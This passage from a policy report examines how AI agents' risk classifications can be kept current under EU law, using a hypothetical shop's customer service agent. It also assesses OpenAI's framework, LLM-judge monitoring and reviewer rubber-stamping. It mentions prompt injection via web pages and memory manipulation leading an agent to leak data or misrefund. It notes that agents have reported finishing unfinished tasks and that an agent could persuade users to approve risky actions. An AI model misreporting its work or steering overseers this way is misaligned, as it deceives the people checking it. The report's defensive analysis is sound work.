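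According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the test's high threshold means that most companies that adapt a model do not take on a provider's duties. This spares small companies much work. It would make little sense for a firm that adds a search tool to document a model it did not train. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects the number to grow.

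The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether repeated modifications add up. Four rounds of retraining that each used 10% of the original compute would total 40%, but no single round would pass the threshold. Orrick also notes that the Act doesn't require companies to tell the original developer about their modifications, and advises developers to require this in their contracts. The same clause could cover new tools, which a developer might otherwise never hear about.

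The compute test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a model legally remains the same model whatever its developer later does to it. The code's rules on updating reports therefore matter much more for a company like OpenAI than the compute test does.

### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI, which wanted to release the product, also wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leadership can reject them, and a committee of its board oversees the process.

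Vague thresholds make such decisions harder to challenge. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the biology threshold does not specify whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI can also change which risks it tracks. In 2025 it dropped persuasion, arguing that the problem needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, calls this unconvincing and cites an evaluation by OpenAI's o3 model that recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research topic. The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the reduction, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

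The framework partly addresses these criticisms. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing major products, and lets employees report suspected violations. It also brings in outside testers, but only when it decides a release needs them and finds them "available and feasible".

ChatGPT agent is good evidence for OpenAI's side, since the company chose the stricter tier when it could have used its results to argue for the lower one. Outside testers found weaknesses, and OpenAI published many of their findings. But the case does not show what a developer would do if a higher tier meant cancelling a launch, because OpenAI had prepared its biology safeguards in advance and could still release the agent under the stricter rating.

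European regulators can now check some of these judgements. Developers that sign the code must give the AI Office their model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026, as its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms. It can test a model itself, require the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

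## Proposals for keeping an agent's classification current while it runs

OpenAI chose the tier for ChatGPT agent before launch, when it knew which tools the agent would have. Many companies add tools to an agent after launch and need a way to notice when its tier no longer fits. Researchers, regulators and a think tank have proposed at least five procedures for this, but there is little evidence on how well they work.

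A hypothetical customer service agent illustrates how these proposals differ. An online shop buys the agent to answer customers' questions using its help pages. The agent can read only those pages and retains no information between conversations, so the shop's assessor puts it in the lowest tier. In March, the shop lets it read web pages to check parcel tracking and manufacturers' manuals. In May, the shop connects it to customers' order history, and in July, the shop lets it pay refunds of up to €50 without approval.

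None of this makes the agent high-risk under the EU AI Act. In their survey of common agents, Nannini and colleagues treat looking up orders and paying refunds as ordinary customer service work, which becomes high-risk only if the agent feeds into decisions about things like credit or insurance. But the danger still grows, because by July hidden instructions on a stranger's web page could lead the agent to reveal a customer's address or refund the wrong person.

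### Comparing the agent with its baseline

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers record an agent's state much as developers record versions of their code. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The provider saves dated snapshots at set intervals, listing the tools the agent can call, what its memory holds and the rules it works under.
2. The provider keeps measuring the agent's behaviour and compares it with the results of the original conformity assessment.
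3. If a difference passes a set threshold, monitoring software alerts the provider, which reassesses the agent.
4. The provider follows a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification, and records its decision.

The procedure is meant for high-risk systems, but the shop could use its own assessment as the baseline. A snapshot from July would list a refund tool that was missing from February's. Dutta and Moharir's test of their inventory showed that such differences are easy to find if the records are complete.

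Measuring behaviour can reveal changes that don't appear in the agent's list of tools. Suppose the agent passed 10% of conversations to staff when the shop assessed it. If nothing had changed, the share in a week with 400 conversations would usually be between 7% and 13%. A fall to 5% would be worth investigating, because the agent might have started settling complaints that staff used to handle.

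Nannini and colleagues present these steps as the minimum for compliance, not as a system they have tested, and they describe several obstacles. An agent may respond to the same request differently each time. The number of possible tool sequences also grows quickly, up to *k*<sup>*n*</sup> for *k* tools and *n* steps. For a six-step task, the shop's agent had one possible sequence when it could only search the help pages. With four tools it has up to 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, which is too many to test them all. Agents have also reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so the shop would have to check its payment records instead of relying on the agent's report of a refund.

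CERRE's idea of a periodic check on accumulated updates uses the same kind of comparison, but less often. CERRE suggests it only for high-risk systems and does not specify how often to check or how to add up the changes. If the shop borrowed the idea and reviewed its agent at the start of every quarter, it would find web reading in April and order history in July. A refund tool added a few days after the July review would run for almost three months before the next one. But the October reviewer would compare the agent with the February version and see all three additions together, even if different teams had approved them separately.

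### Certificates for a level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs everything. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, at level 3 a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, and at level 4 an approver. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency.

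Under one proposal, an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level, and the body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would cover a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it and require the developer to reapply, though minor updates could get a faster review.

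Feng and colleagues also sketch a test for finding an agent's level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is at level 5. If not, they repeat the tasks with someone available to approve or reject actions, then with someone who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. An agent that waits for approval before paying a refund would fail the first round because nobody would be there to approve the refund.

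The shop's developer would have to renew the certificate in March, May and July, because each addition changes the agent's tools. But the level might stay the same each time, because an agent can look up an order with as little supervision as it needs to read a help page. The certificate therefore prompts reviews at the right times, but its level is a poor measure of how much harm the agent could do. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that an agent that needs only a simple approval to carry out a risky task may be about as risky as one that needs none.

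The certificate would also have to specify whose approval counts. The person talking to the shop's agent is a customer, who would approve their own refund. The approval step at ServiceNow had the same weakness.

The levels have been more widely adopted than the certificates, which Feng and colleagues present only as one possible use of the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for assigning risk tiers to agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

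### Limits on combinations of abilities

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends a "rule of 2" for agents that work without human supervision. Such an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes unchecked information, it can access sensitive data, and it acts automatically. An agent with all three could read an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it out. Checking an agent against the rule doesn't require comparing it with an earlier version.

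The AEPD traces the rule to browser security in 2021. Nannini and colleagues trace the version for agents to Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" and to a framework that Meta published in October 2025. The AEPD accepts three combinations:

- An agent that reads unchecked information and can access sensitive data needs human supervision for any action that has an effect.
- An agent that can access sensitive data and act automatically may use only information whose integrity and security the organisation can guarantee.
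- An agent that reads unchecked information and acts automatically may not access sensitive or personal data.

The shop's agent had the first property from the start, because customers can type anything into a chat. Web reading adds another unchecked source, and order history gives the agent access to personal data. The AEPD counts automatically creating a reply to an email as an action, so a chat reply may count too. On that reading, the agent breaks the rule and needs supervision from May, rather than from July, when it can pay refunds.

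The stricter reading makes sense because an agent that opens a web page sends a request to whoever runs the page, and the address it requests can contain a customer's details. Web reading did little harm in March, when the agent had no private data to leak, but became a way to leak data in May. The shop could have staff approve refunds and check replies that use order data. Switching off web reading for those conversations would remove one route of attack, but would not be enough by itself because customers' messages would still be unchecked.

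The AEPD also recommends limits on memory. In one of its examples, a customer service agent stores details of every case in one shared memory, and a customer manipulates it into revealing information about someone else. The AEPD advises organisations to consider separating memories by task, case and user, setting strict retention periods, and making it possible to turn memory off for risky tasks. It also wants organisations to be able to stop a user's memory from influencing certain actions. If the shop added memory, this control would prevent a customer from telling the agent in spring that they always get full refunds and benefiting from that claim in autumn.

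The rule of two is quick to apply and works for agents that nobody has assessed. But it can miss harms that do not come from an attack, so an agent that unfairly refuses refunds could pass. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity and a starting point for a fuller analysis.

### Security questions for software updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, offers another way to examine each change. The European Commission published its final guidance on the law, with 67 practical examples, on 27 July 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding.

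According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the draft a manufacturer may ask whether a software update introduces new threat vectors (routes for an attack), enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. The manufacturer then checks whether its original risk assessment covered these risks. A summary by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, indicates that the Commission kept this approach in the final guidance.

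Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists the draft's examples of threat vectors, which include interfaces, communication channels and external dependencies. Web reading adds at least one of these. Access to order history makes a successful attack more damaging because there is now data worth stealing, and the ability to issue refunds lets an attacker steal money. Unless the original assessment covered these risks, each addition could be a substantial modification. The product would then count as newly placed on the market, and whoever made or commissioned the change would become its manufacturer, as Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains.

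Releasing a new feature together with a security fix does not affect whether the feature is a substantial modification, according to a recital of the law reproduced by Springlex (2024).

The law may not apply to the shop's agent, since Nannini and colleagues note that an agent supplied purely as a web service may fall outside it. The law covers cybersecurity, not ordinary mistakes such as refunding the wrong order because two customers have the same name. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how authorities will apply the test. The shop could still use the questions voluntarily.

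### Which proposal catches which change

The table assumes that the original assessment covered only the help pages and that the shop follows each procedure even where no law requires it.

| Proposal | Web reading | Order history | Refunds | Control that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded state | Flagged at the next snapshot | Flagged at the next snapshot | Flagged at the next snapshot | A reassessment if needed, and a written decision |
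| Autonomy certificate | Renewal needed | Renewal needed | Renewal needed | New tests and a limit on the agent's autonomy |
| Periodic check | Found at the next review | Found at the next review, together with web reading | Found at the next review, together with the other two | A new assessment if the combined change is substantial |
| Rule of two | Not flagged, because customers' messages were already unchecked | Flagged if replies count as actions | Flagged | Human supervision, or removal of one of the three properties |
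| Cyber Resilience Act questions | Flagged as a new route for attacks | Flagged because attacks could do more damage | Flagged as a new kind of attack | A new security assessment |

The rule of two is the only proposal that allows web reading, and the only one that judges the agent's abilities in combination every time someone applies it. The shop could sensibly apply it before each change and compare snapshots afterwards to find unreported changes.

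### Tests of automatic detection

Software can compare lists of tools reliably, but there is much less evidence that it can recognise a harmful change in behaviour. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, an open-source program that monitors a language model in use. Other language models, acting as judges, score the monitored model's answers on criteria such as privacy and transparency. A person must approve a model before it enters service, and GOVLLM suspends it if its scores fall below a set level. GOVLLM treats strong disagreement between judges as a reason to ask a person.

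Dussert tested whether the judges could recognise violations, using 49 prompts and answers already marked with the correct verdicts. The judges, four small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, answered four yes-or-no questions about each case, with the questions in three different orders. On average, the best judge matched the marked verdicts 69.1% of the time and the worst 51.5%, little better than chance. One reordering cut the best judge's score on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%.

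Using the strongest judge for each criterion raised the overall score to 72.6%. That figure is probably too high, because Dussert chose the judges using the same 49 cases. Each criterion also had at most ten cases, and Dussert estimates that the true margin of error on a criterion is close to 30 percentage points either way. The worst judge's explanations nearly always matched its own verdicts, so a reviewer could not have identified it by looking for inconsistent reasoning.

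Dussert chose small models so that organisations could keep their data on their own computers, but larger models might judge better. More basically, the study did not test whether GOVLLM detects drift in real use. The program also scores answers, not permissions. After gaining the refund tool, the shop's agent might answer questions about deliveries just as well as before, so its scores would not fall.

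Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that introduced an "Agent Stability Index" to directly measure changes in systems made up of several agents. By their account, the study found that drift was measurable but did not progress steadily, and that current monitoring is not designed to detect it. Even a good index would only show that behaviour had changed, and someone would still have to decide whether the agent had become more dangerous.

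### Cost and false alarms

Repeating a full assessment after every change would take a lot of work. Feng and colleagues' test can take five rounds to rate one agent, and the shop would have needed it three times between March and July. Their faster renewal for minor updates would reduce this work, and so would keeping the test results for parts that a change did not affect, as EU product rules allow. The shop could also start with checks that take minutes, such as comparing two lists of tools or applying the rule of two, which can show whether a longer assessment is worthwhile.

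Human approval also makes customers wait. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the disputed action and the steps that depend on it, so the agent could answer a question about delivery while a refund awaited approval. They also think requiring approval for every payment is too crude, since a small routine payment needs less scrutiny than a large one. The shop's €50 limit follows this logic, but a manipulated agent could still pay 200 refunds of €50, a total of €10,000, without asking anyone. A limit on the daily total would prevent this.

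False alarms are a problem mainly for measures of behaviour. Suppose the shop tracks ten independent measures each week, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Setting each measure's false alarm rate at 0.5% would reduce the weekly chance to about 5%, but the shop would take longer to notice real changes. Checking for new tools or permissions avoids this problem, because any difference between two accurate snapshots is real. The shop can therefore investigate every change in permissions and set wider thresholds for behaviour.

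### Reviewers who approve everything

Several of these procedures end with a person making a decision, but that person may not be paying attention, just as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents were not. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". They also warn that an agent with aims of its own might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

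The AEPD responds by setting conditions for effective supervision. A reviewer needs the authority to overrule the agent, suitable training, independence from pressure, the relevant information and enough time for each decision. The time available is easy to check. For example, an employee who has to approve 300 refunds in a six-hour shift has 72 seconds for each refund, which may be too little to read the conversation and look up the order. For decisions that greatly affect people, the AEPD suggests considering a second reviewer.

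These conditions make careful review possible but do not guarantee it. The shop could measure how careful its reviewers are by occasionally adding a fake refund request they should refuse, much as Anthropic did with commands in its experiment. If the reviewers approved most of the fakes, the shop would know its approval step was not working and could lower the refund limit or take the tool away.

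### Suppliers who change a model without notice

The shop's agent runs on a model that another company controls. If that company replaces the model, the agent keeps the same tools, memory and permissions, so the rule of two gives the same result. An autonomy certificate would no longer be valid, but the shop would not know this unless someone told it. CERRE finds that the AI Act largely does not specify how companies should notify each other of modifications.

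The AEPD advises organisations to control which updates go live and to keep a way to restore the previous version. A large customer may be able to get this into a contract, but a small shop often has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The shop can still run a fixed set of test conversations every night, including refund requests that the agent should refuse. The set has to be fairly large, because if a new model wrongly grants 2% of such requests, 50 tests would miss the problem 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup>), while 200 tests would miss it less than 2% of the time.

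The companies that run an agent's tools can also change them. Nannini and colleagues point out that operators of outside tools fall almost entirely outside the AI Act's categories, and that without a contract the Act only encourages them to cooperate. An agent that finds its own tools may use one whose operator has never heard of the shop. The AEPD recommends a catalogue of approved services that records each one's version and reliability. If the agent can call only those services, the shop at least knows which companies' changes to watch for.
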